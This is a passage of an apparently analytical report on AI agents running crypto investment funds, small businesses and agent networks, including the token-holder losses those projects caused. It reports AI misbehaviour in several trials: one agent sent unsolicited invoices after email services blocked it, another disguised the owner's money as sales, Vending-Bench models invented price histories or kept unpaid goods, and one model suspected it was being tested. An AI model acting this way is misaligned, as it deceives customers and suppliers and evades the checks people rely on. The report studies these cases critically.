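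ai16z renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025, after a16z objected to the name. Its developers were still working on an "autonomous investor" at that point, according to elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*. In April 2026 a token holder filed a proposed class action in New York. The complaint alleged that people had run the supposedly AI-run fund all along. It also alleged that a switch to a new token in late 2025 had multiplied the supply tenfold and left only 60% of it for existing holders, as Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* describes.

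No court ruled on these allegations. In August 2026 Walters announced a settlement that handed over the remaining treasury. He also declared the token dead and began winding down the project's foundation. He called the claim ridiculous and said the team lacked the money to fight it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's total value at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion. The settlement is evidence that the team had the final say over the treasury, because it could sign the treasury away, whatever an agent was doing from day to day.

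### Sekoia and Vader AI

Sekoia came closer to being an agent that funds other agents. Anand Iyer, a venture capitalist, started it on Virtuals in November 2024. It used one agent to talk to the public, one to assess investments and one to carry out transactions. Agents and their makers could pitch to it on social media, and it publicly turned many of them down. Milk Road repeated a claim that hundreds pitched every day, and reported that the fund had made only five investments, with a 17.6-fold return on those it had sold.

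That return is weak evidence of skill, because it came from only five purchases and almost every agent token was rising that winter. It is also unclear how much the AI decided. *sekoia by Virtuals*, a profile on the price-tracking site CoinGecko, says that Sekoia used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make recommendations without human intervention. It also presents full autonomy as a goal and describes a move away from "human-assisted decisions". Both statements can be true if the AI made recommendations and a person approved them, which would put Sekoia among firms where AI advises.

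Sekoia promised to spend 10% of its gains buying and destroying its own tokens, which should raise the price of the rest. CoinGecko later showed the token down 99.9% from its peak, with a total value of about $55,000 and $3.41 of trading in a day.

Vader AI had the most ambitious plan for a network. Its document *Agentic Investment DAO* describes a fund that other AI agents could join as investors. Further funds would follow, each managed by its own agent, which could hire or build more agents. Each fund would pass 20% of its fees to Vader AI. Another project document stated the aim of becoming the largest owner of agent-run organisations. If the plan had worked, thousands of treasuries would have depended on one agent's judgement.

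The funds Vader AI did launch were smaller. The first bought tokens of Virtuals agents worth between $700,000 and $5 million each, and a second bought tokens of agents worth even less. Investors filled the first in 30 seconds and the second in 20, according to Bankless' *Return of the Sith AI*. Bankless also reported that the first fund was up 42% with only 17% of its capital invested. If the 42% applied to the whole fund, those investments had gained almost 250%; if it applied only to the invested part, the fund had gained about 7%.

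These funds did create ties between agents, since an agent-branded fund owned other agents' tokens. But buying tokens from existing holders would not have funded those agents. The project's own documents promised that agents would invest in Vader AI's funds, but they are not evidence that any did.

The project later planned a service in which agents would choose which new Virtuals launches to back, while users kept custody of their money. In September 2025 it gave up investing and began paying people to film household chores as training data for robots. By October 2026 its token had lost more than 99% of its peak value and the old fund website was offline, according to Solana Compass' *VaderAI*.

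### Did an AI make the trades?

The best evidence on this first wave is *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, which Jay Yu, Amy Zhao and Danning Sui published in May 2026. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Zhao is affiliated with Ava Labs, a blockchain company. These ties may have influenced their view that the poor results reflect an immature market and not a flaw in the idea, but the data they report are still unflattering to the industry.

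The study began with 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects and a list of 182 venture-funded ones. Most supplied infrastructure such as computing power. About 1,035 presented themselves as using AI to invest or give investment advice on blockchains. The study looked closely at ten of these, selected to favour large projects and a spread of strategies, so they are not a representative sample.

Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money: ai16z, a Virtuals agent called Axelrod, and Alpha Arena, a public contest in which AI models trade their organiser's funds. Two placed money in passive strategies, and five offered advice or simulated trades. Four had public wallet addresses, so the authors could see their transactions but could not establish whether an AI had started a transaction or a person had signed it by hand.

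The software is part of the obstacle. Eliza's core cannot trade, so a developer has to add a trading plug-in from a collection of more than 90, and outsiders cannot see which plug-ins an agent has. At each step, the software gives the model information such as wallet balances and prices, and the model picks an action from those the plug-ins allow. As with x402 payments, the blockchain shows only which wallet acted.

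The paper also draws on interviews with the teams behind Eliza and Virtuals. The Eliza team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team, whose platform had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, described most of them as simple connections to other software, with few capable of advanced execution. Both teams had strong reasons to promote their products, so their admissions of these limits are better evidence than the projects' websites.

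These admissions also concern older models. DegenAI ran on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and Sekoia on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so the interviews are a poor guide to what a new agent fund could do. Verification remains a problem, though, because a better model's transactions look the same on a blockchain.

### Treasuries that held other agents' tokens

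*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* lists the largest holdings of ten agent treasuries, which include some cross-holdings. Aiccelerate DAO held the token of bAInance Labs, which held the token of kotopia. All three used the Eliza software. ai16z held DegenAI, and both ai16z and Big PharmAI held their own tokens.

The table shows seven of the ten. The last column is the highest total value of a project's token divided by the highest value of its treasury.

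| Project | Largest holdings | Highest treasury value | Highest token value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | degenai, fxn, ai16z | $23.0 million | $2,717 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | SOL, bAInance, Ropirito | $172,000 | $275 million | 1,599 |
| bAInance Labs | WSOL, kotopia | $692,000 | $7.8 million | 11 |
| kotopia | SOL, USDC, koto | $1.07 million | $1.1 million | 1.04 |
| Big PharmAI | BIO, SOL, Big PharmAI | $695,000 | $57.9 million | 83 |
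| Vader AI | ETH, USDC, VIRTUAL | $27,000 | $143 million | 5,193 |
| Axelrod | VIRTUAL, ETH, cbBTC | $2,200 | $22.7 million | 10,112 |

The chain from Aiccelerate to kotopia involved little money. Aiccelerate's treasury never exceeded $172,000, so its stake in bAInance was trivial next to the $275 million market value of Aiccelerate's own token. The chain does show that such links form easily, without any central plan, among small projects that share software and an audience.

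The study records which tokens the treasuries held, but not whether they bought them or received them as gifts. Gifts of new tokens were common among projects built on Eliza. A cross-holding that began as a gift is not funding, though it can still spread losses.

The paper puts the ratios for both Vader AI and Axelrod above 10,000, but its own figures give Vader AI a ratio of about 5,200. For nearly all the projects, the treasury peaked after the token price did, often by days or weeks, so the gap on the day of the highest price was even wider than the table shows. For comparison, the study puts established blockchain finance projects such as Aave and Uniswap below 1, but it measures them against customer deposits, which aren't quite the same as a treasury.

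### What the token holders lost

To measure returns, the authors followed 11 treasuries on the Solana blockchain and 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. Seven of the 11 projects used Eliza, and the others included Truth Terminal and Zerebro. The authors left out Virtuals agents because people had to buy VIRTUAL before they could buy any agent's token, which made it hard to tell which agent someone's VIRTUAL was meant for. The results therefore do not cover Sekoia or Vader AI.

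The method treats any increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's median price, and any decrease as a sale. It matches sales with the oldest purchases first. Suppose a wallet receives 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $2, then sends away 150 when the price is $3. The first 100 made $2 each and the next 50 made $1 each, a realised gain of $250. If the price then falls to 50 cents, the 50 tokens left, which cost $100, are worth $25, a paper loss of $75. The total gain is then $175.

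By this measure, the holders had together lost $191.7 million by the end of February 2026. The tokens had fallen 88% to 99% from their highs, with an average fall of 93%. By comparison, SOL, Solana's own currency, fell 54% from peak to trough over the main study period.

Transfers between holders were much larger than the net figure. About 259,000 wallets made money, and the top 1% of them, 2,590 wallets, took 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion. These figures imply that the winners together made about $2.2 billion and the losers, about 575,000 wallets, lost about $2.4 billion. The paper compares this distribution of gains and losses with that of Ponzi schemes, but stresses that it is not accusing anyone of fraud.

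Aiccelerate, a small project with fewer than 10,000 holders, accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million net loss. The $166 million is an estimate, made by multiplying the project's average result per wallet by its number of wallets. A single Aiccelerate wallet lost $56.7 million. The other ten projects had a combined net loss of about $26 million.

The owner of that wallet may not have bought the tokens. The authors acknowledge that the method cannot tell a purchase from a transfer or a free handout. A founder who received 10 million free tokens when the price was $5 would appear in the data to have spent $50 million, and a 93% fall in the price would count as a $46.5 million loss. If some of the biggest losses are of this kind, the total overstates what people paid and lost, and the data understate the gains of insiders who sold free tokens early. The finding that most wallets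 lost money depends much less on a few giant wallets than the total does.

A few of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It gives the holders' combined peak gain as more than $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. The lower figure may be for ai16z alone, since the paper also gives that project a peak of $2.45 billion. According to the summary, the median holder lost money on every project, but the detailed results show a median of zero for two of them.

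The treasuries' results look much better, with a combined gain of $34.3 million. The paper describes them as retaining over $30 million in paper gains. But its survey of ten projects puts the treasury of ai16z, one of the projects with a strongly positive treasury result, at $138,957 in November 2025, down from a peak of $23 million. The same method probably explains the discrepancy. It counts a token received as a gift at launch, when it cost almost nothing, as a cheap purchase, and counts moving that token to another wallet later as a profitable sale.

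Token holders did not reliably share in the treasuries' gains. Aiccelerate's treasury made money while its holders lost heavily, and Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders gained overall. This would be expected if most tokens gave holders no claim on the treasury. Zerebro's treasury and its holders as a group both made money, although its median holder lost 19 cents. Group totals can make a project look better than it was for ordinary holders if insiders are included. A proposed class action, reported by the ABA Journal, alleges that Zerebro's founders secretly controlled the supply of its token.

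### Agents that pay to start new ones

In the cases so far, it is hard to tell whether an agent or its owner decided to hold another agent's token. The funding is more explicit in systems where one agent creates another.

Spore.fun, which began at the end of 2024, runs each agent in sealed hardware with its own wallet. The agent issues a token on a website for meme coins and has to raise enough from it to pay for its computing. An agent that succeeds can produce offspring, whose instructions are altered copies of its own, and one that fails shuts down. This process, which the designers present as evolution, selects for agents that can get speculators to buy a token, which an agent could do very well without providing a useful service to anyone.

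Automaton, open-source software that Conway Research released in 2026, runs agents that pay for their own model and server from a wallet and stop when the money runs out. An agent can also rent a server for a new agent, write its first instructions and send it start-up money. In that case one agent funds another directly, and the funding doesn't depend on a token price.

An agent can survive without supporting itself, because a person normally supplies the first agent's money. Suppose someone deposits $1,000 and the agent spends $100 a month on computing. It can run for ten months without any customers. If it starts by giving half the deposit to a child agent with the same costs, both can run for five months, and the group will appear to be growing even though it earns nothing. Only comparing the agents' income from customers with their spending can show whether they support themselves.

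## Can AI agents run an organisation that pays for itself?

An agent pays for itself if the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a week, at least covers the cost of running it. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition with five costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

The inference cost is the charge for running the AI model. In one illustration, an agent earns $5 for designing a poster and spends 75 cents on running costs.

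The five costs cover the expenses of an agent that sells only its own computer work. An agent that runs a shop also has to pay for stock, rent, wages and advertising, which can easily exceed its computing bill. The revenue should come from independent customers, because an agent can raise its sales figures by buying from itself.

### The cost of three days in business

A seven-model trial that Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026 gives figures on whether AI agents can pay for themselves. Each agent had $300 in a bank account, a Mac mini, an email address and a way to take card payments, and was told to make as much money as it could. The seven accounts together fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, not counting about $2,800 for inference, which the lab paid separately.

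| Item | Average per agent over 72 hours |
|---|---|
| Inference | About $400 |
| Tools, fees, advertising and other purchases | About $51 |
| Hosting | Nothing, because the lab supplied the computers |
| Failed attempts | Part of the two sums above |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |

The average agent therefore needed about $150 a day to break even. An agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects for $49 and up, so ten sales in three days would have been enough, before card fees.

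The agents kept 83% of their money only because someone else paid for the models. If each had paid for its own inference, its $300 would have run out after about two days.

One cause of the missing revenue is that the agents' websites had only 11 genuine visitors between them. If one visitor in fifty normally buys, 11 visitors will produce no sales about 80% of the time. The trial is therefore poor evidence about the quality of the products, though it strongly suggests that the agents could not find customers.

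The agents tried to make up for this by emailing strangers, and sent 2,797 emails in all. An agent running Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and offered to rewrite their CVs for a fee. When email services blocked the Qwen agent, it switched to sending invoices through Stripe, which emails them directly to recipients. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, for audits nobody had ordered. The Grok agent copied the method on a small scale, which brought the total invoiced to $12,431. The lab stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

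Accounting software that records a sale when an invoice goes out would have shown the Qwen agent as by far the most profitable of the seven. An agent-run fund looking for a business to invest in might well have picked it.

The agents also worked for less than the full 72 hours, because almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time. One slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

### Where the other $347.50 went

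In the earlier *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave one agent control of an existing business, an iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. The lab reported a $447 loss in its headline, but the agent started with only $350 and still had $250.50 at the end.

The account balances fell by $99.50, the price of a campaign in which the agent hired 50 people to test the app. The agent set up the campaign so that the testers had a reason to pay for the app, which would have made the owner's money look like sales revenue.

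The other $347.50 of the headline loss was probably spent on inference, which the lab also counted in its loss for the later trial. If so, the model cost about $1.08 per million tokens (small chunks of text) it read, compared with about $10 in the later trial. Discounts for text a model has already processed might explain the gap, but the two trials may also have counted tokens differently.

The agent was a good programmer and made several real improvements to the app's code. But it spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise, and bot checks and login errors stopped it almost everywhere. It got around one bot check by asking the founder of a patients' forum to post about the app for it, and he agreed. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. It ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

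### The newest models lost money too

In December 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published a similar trial with newer models. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds.

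All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, though some found customers. Rescheck Desk made four sales and lost $134, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every entrant, so agents ranked higher mostly by spending less. Also, 77 hours is a short time to judge a new business, since many sound ones lose money for months.

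### Shops that ran for longer

Longer trials give an agent time to learn and win regular customers. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell metal cubes far below cost.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the shop grew to four vending machines in three cities. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Besides running on better models, the agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and Anthropic counted such procedures among the most effective changes.

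Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. The same problem could affect any network that relies on one agent to supervise another.

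The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. One agent offered a staff member a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Project Vend is also weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than its profits suggest. Anthropic did not let the AI shopkeeper pay suppliers itself, so that a person would check each purchase. People also stocked the shelves, and the customers were mostly Anthropic's own employees, who eventually tired of pressing for discounts. A version in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom had tougher customers. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

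### A café and a store

Andon Labs, which built the vending machines with Anthropic, moved on to ordinary shops within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas.

Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported that the café served 50 to 80 customers a day. It had sales of more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early figures did not prove that the café would fail.

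By November, sales had fallen to fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Many of the first customers had probably come out of curiosity. At this level of trade, the café would still lose money even if the model were free, because ten customers spending $8 each would bring in $80 a day, which would not pay one barista for a shift.

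Mona's mistakes illustrate the cost of failed attempts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of the limited text that the model can take in at once (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

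A bigger memory might not be enough, however. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested earlier models on a simulated vending machine, and every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. These breakdowns did not tend to happen when the model's memory filled up.

Andon Labs' store in San Francisco has a larger budget but is also losing money. The company gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes press reports that, five months after the opening, $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. At that average rate of $8,000 a month,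 the rest would last less than eight months, although some of the early spending was presumably for setting up the store.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. One clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." The experiment may therefore overstate what the agent can do alone, even though the store loses money.

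### A year of simulated trade

Simulations let researchers test a full year of business cheaply. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its final bank balance.

The leading models make money here. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. That is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

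Some of the agents' profits came from dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers. A real supplier would soon stop delivering to such a customer or sue it.

Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while the older Opus 5 made $11,182. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also suspected that it was being tested, recalled details of the paper describing the test, and mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

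### Agents as investors

An agent that cannot find customers might try to support itself by investing instead. Its returns should be judged against those from holding the same assets. If a group of tokens rises 50% and an agent trading them makes 30%, its investors earn 20 percentage points less than if they had held the tokens.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026. They found no general AI method shown to earn more than its risks would explain, after costs, across different market conditions and with substantial sums. They stress that some AI strategies may still have made money. Trading firms have little reason to publish a method that works.

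Many of the impressive results come from tests on past prices, which are especially unreliable for language models. A model asked to predict the 2023 market may have read about it in training. Zhu and Cai cite research in which models seemed to be forecasting but were recalling financial facts. They also cite a well-known result that disappeared when other researchers removed information that would not have been available at the time. Simulated trades can also leave out fees, delays and the effect of a large order on the price.

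Real-time evidence is scarcer and less favourable. Zhu and Cai describe a study in which AI-managed household portfolios held few assets and earned no statistically significant excess return. Another study suggests that hedge funds marketed as using AI did relatively well at first, but their advantage can fade as the technology spreads.

Live contests such as Alpha Arena avoid the memory problem because future prices can't be in a model's training data, but a model can still win by luck. If eight models with no skill each have an independent 50% chance of beating a buy-and-hold portfolio, at least one will beat it 99.6% of the time. A winner would have to keep winning through rising and falling markets before its record was good evidence of skill.

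Running costs make the task harder for small funds. The average agent in the seven-model trial spent $133 a day on inference, which comes to about $49,000 a year. To cover that, a fund of $100,000 would have to beat holding by 49 percentage points a year, while a fund of $10 million would need only half a point. This gives agents a reason to pool money in large funds, although large orders move prices against the buyer.

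### How quickly these results go out of date

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that pace, it more than doubled from August 2026, when the seven-model trial was under way, to December. A failure by Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025 is therefore almost no guide to what an agent could do in 2027.

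METR's 27-hour figure is for a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. A shop that got only half its orders right would soon lose its customers. Much of a manager's work, such as deciding whether anybody wants the product, also has no answer to check against.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A manager with these habits would be slow to drop a failing product.

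Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Epoch's grading and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Yet Fable 5.2 did badly at running the vending machine. A fund choosing an agent to run a business would learn little from the agent's benchmark scores. Its trading record would be a better guide, but most agents don't have one yet.

Current models are thus much better at doing work than those of 2025, but the December trial suggests that they still cannot build a profitable business in a few days. No one has published a comparable year-long trial with real money and the newest models.

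### What it would take to stop needing outside money

Cutting costs is the easier part of breaking even. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour for agents using the model MiniMax-M2.5. At that rate, 72 hours would cost $72 instead of $400, and the revenue from three $49 audits would cover that and the $51 of other purchases.

The agent would still have to sell the three audits. Qu and colleagues cite studies in which agents earned more from freelance tasks than the tasks cost them, but those agents were given a client and a defined job. They also mention an agent that reportedly made about $200 in a week from over 2,000 blog posts. Running the model all week at a dollar an hour would alone have cost $168.

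Finding customers depends partly on whether websites let agents use them. Many websites block automated accounts with identity checks and puzzles, and they have good reason to when agents send thousands of unwanted emails. An AI-run organisation can therefore pay for itself only if other businesses are willing to deal with its agents and those agents can resist customers who try to cheat them.

To survive in the long term, a self-funding agent needs a reserve as well as enough income to meet the break-even condition. If it exactly breaks even on average, a long enough run of bad days will eventually exhaust any fixed treasury.

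Even a profitable agent can run out of money. If daily results are independent, the chance that a treasury of B dollars ever runs out is roughly e^(−2mB/s²), where m is the average daily surplus and s is the standard deviation of the daily result. An agent with an average surplus of $10 a day and a standard deviation of $100 has about a 55% chance of running out if it starts with $300, and about a 5% chance if it starts with $1,500. Someone has to provide that reserve at the start, and the agent becomes independent only once it has earned enough to replace that money.

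Agents cannot cover their losses by funding one another. If ten agents each lose $150 a day to model providers, landlords and suppliers, the group needs $1,500 a day from outside, no matter how its members lend to or invest in one another. Investors or token buyers have to provide that money until customers do.

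## What happens when agents decide where capital goes?

Whoever hands out start-up money influences which kinds of organisation become common. If agents hand it out and favour organisations whose treasuries grow quickly, those organisations will hold more and more of the network's capital, whether or not their growth is useful to anyone.

### Selection by reinvestment

This process resembles natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Agent-run shops could meet all three. They run on different instructions, anyone can copy a successful shop's instructions into a new shop, and profitable shops have more money to pay for copies. Reinvestment has much the same effect without copying, because a shop that puts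 its profit back into the business controls more capital the next month.

Suppose strategy A starts with 1% of a network's capital and grows 20% a month, while strategy B has the other 99% and grows 10% a month. They are equal after n months, when

0.01 × 1.2ⁿ = 0.99 × 1.1ⁿ, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53.

The change is easy to overlook at first. A holds 7.5% of the capital after two years and 19% after three, but 65% after five.

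A strategy's activities affect the result only by changing its growth rate. A's shops might write better software, or they might send invoices for work nobody ordered, as one agent did in the seven-model trial. The founders may have wanted a steady income or a service for their town, but those aims also matter only if they change the growth rate.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a small experiment on this kind of selection. Twenty agents, differing only in their instructions, earned money by answering arithmetic problems and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced each bankrupt one. One version of the market rewarded accuracy and another rewarded using little processing, and the two populations came to behave differently. Arithmetic answers are easy to check, but where buyers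 can't judge quality, selection is more likely to favour whatever looks good to them.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that companies that give more of their work to AI will outcompete the rest, as a clothing maker with industrial looms would beat one that insisted on hand looms. This argument assumes that AI does the work better or more cheaply. That may already be true of writing code, but the shops and startups run by AI so far have mostly lost money.

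### What slows the fast growers down

The growth rates in the example could not last, since a network that started with $100 million would hold about $30 billion by month 53. But the date when A catches up depends only on the ratio between the two monthly growth factors, so A would catch up just as quickly if it grew about 9% a month and the slower rate were zero.

Falling returns can stop A's share of the network's capital from rising. A strategy that works well for ten shops may work badly for ten thousand, because they compete for the same customers. Suppose A's growth rate starts near 20% and falls by half a percentage point for every 1% of the network's capital that A holds. When A holds a fifth of the capital, it grows at 10%. If the rest of the network also grows at 10%, A's share stops rising there.

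Taxes have a weaker effect if they apply equally to everyone. A 30% tax on profits would cut the growth rates to 14% and 7%, and A would catch up after about six years instead of four and a half.

Withdrawals matter more, because owners differ in how much they take out. If A's owners spend half of its profits, A grows 10% a month and never gains on B. Suppose instead that two groups of shops each earn 10% a month, but one pays half of its profits to its founders and the other reinvests everything. If the reinvesting group starts with 1% of the capital, it has half after a little over eight years, even though its shops are no better at business and do less for their founders in the meantime.

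*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) predicts that, across the economy as a whole, economic selection will favour firms that retain more money to reinvest. Firms can reinvest the value of their output minus wages, payments to households that own capital, depreciation and net taxes. All of these deductions except depreciation go to people or their governments.

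The other unrealistic assumption is steady growth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers how selection works when copies of an AI can all fail together. Suppose a strategy is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% in any month. If the copies have their bad months at different times, their combined capital grows by about 10% a month. If they all have bad months at the same time, one good month and one bad month leave them with 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of their starting capital, so the group shrinks over time.

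Selection should therefore work against shared weaknesses in the long run, but may do so too late. A strategy that grows 20% a month with a 1% monthly chance of losing everything still has a 59% chance of surviving the 53 months it would need to reach half of the capital.

### When agents treat price as evidence

A fund's agent needs a way to tell which organisations are doing well, and a token's price is the easiest measure to get. Price can be good evidence because it reflects the judgement of other buyers with money at stake, but it is much weaker evidence if those buyers also relied on the price.

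Suppose each 1% rise in a token's price leads agents to buy enough to raise it another 0.5%. Ignoring compounding, a 10% rise then brings a further 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%. If each 1% brings a further 0.9%, the total is 100%. If each 1% brings a further 1% or more, the price keeps rising until the buyers run out of money or enough holders decide to sell.

A higher token price can also improve the business. If a shop has kept a million of its own tokens, selling them raises $100,000 at 10 cents each and $200,000 at 20 cents. The shop can spend the extra $100,000 on advertising and win customers, which partly justifies the higher price. An equally good shop whose token did not happen to rise early raises less money and may fail, which will make the agents that ignored it seem right.

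Hadfield and Koh explain that prices stay informative despite agents' mistakes provided that each buyer is too small to move the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A network of funds that all run on the same model could break both conditions, especially if they buy thinly traded tokens.

The AI-branded tokens that peaked together in early 2025 fit this description, but people did much of the buying, so the tokens' prices are weak evidence of how agents react to prices.

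The closest experiment used status reports instead of prices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B two. In one test, all the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A turned away then chose B, and the eight still waiting went back to A.

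In another test, A had recovered from a failure, but the official report still listed it as down. When agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a record of one successful request at A, all nine with unfinished jobs chose it. A completed six jobs while B stood idle. Dividing the agents sensibly between the two would have completed eight. Giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, helped groups running on two other models spread out.

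Crowding might last longer in a token market than at a server, though none of these experiments tested that. An agent that joins a crowded server risks immediate rejection, whereas each new buyer of a token raises the price of the tokens that earlier buyers hold.

### Choosing between offers

To spend money well, agents have to compare what different sellers offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Microsoft, tested whether agents do this in a simulated market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Customers wanted restaurant meals or building work with particular features. A suitable order was worth twice its average price, so a customer agent that paid $8 for a meal with an average price of $10 scored $20 minus $8, or $12. If the restaurant lacked the parking the customer had asked for, the meal was worth nothing and the agent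 scored minus $8.

When the researchers gave each customer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

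Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the building market.

A fund's agent with the same habit would back whichever startup pitched first, so startups would have more reason to reply quickly than to improve their products. The bias may be weaker in a real network, because the experiment used models from 2025 and did not let agents learn from earlier deals. A real fund can watch its investments for months and stop backing the kinds that fail. But an investment has no checklist of required features, so offers are harder to compare than they were in the experiment.

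### Leaving the checks to someone else

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

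The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the teams' programs missed many more patients than those of single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models.

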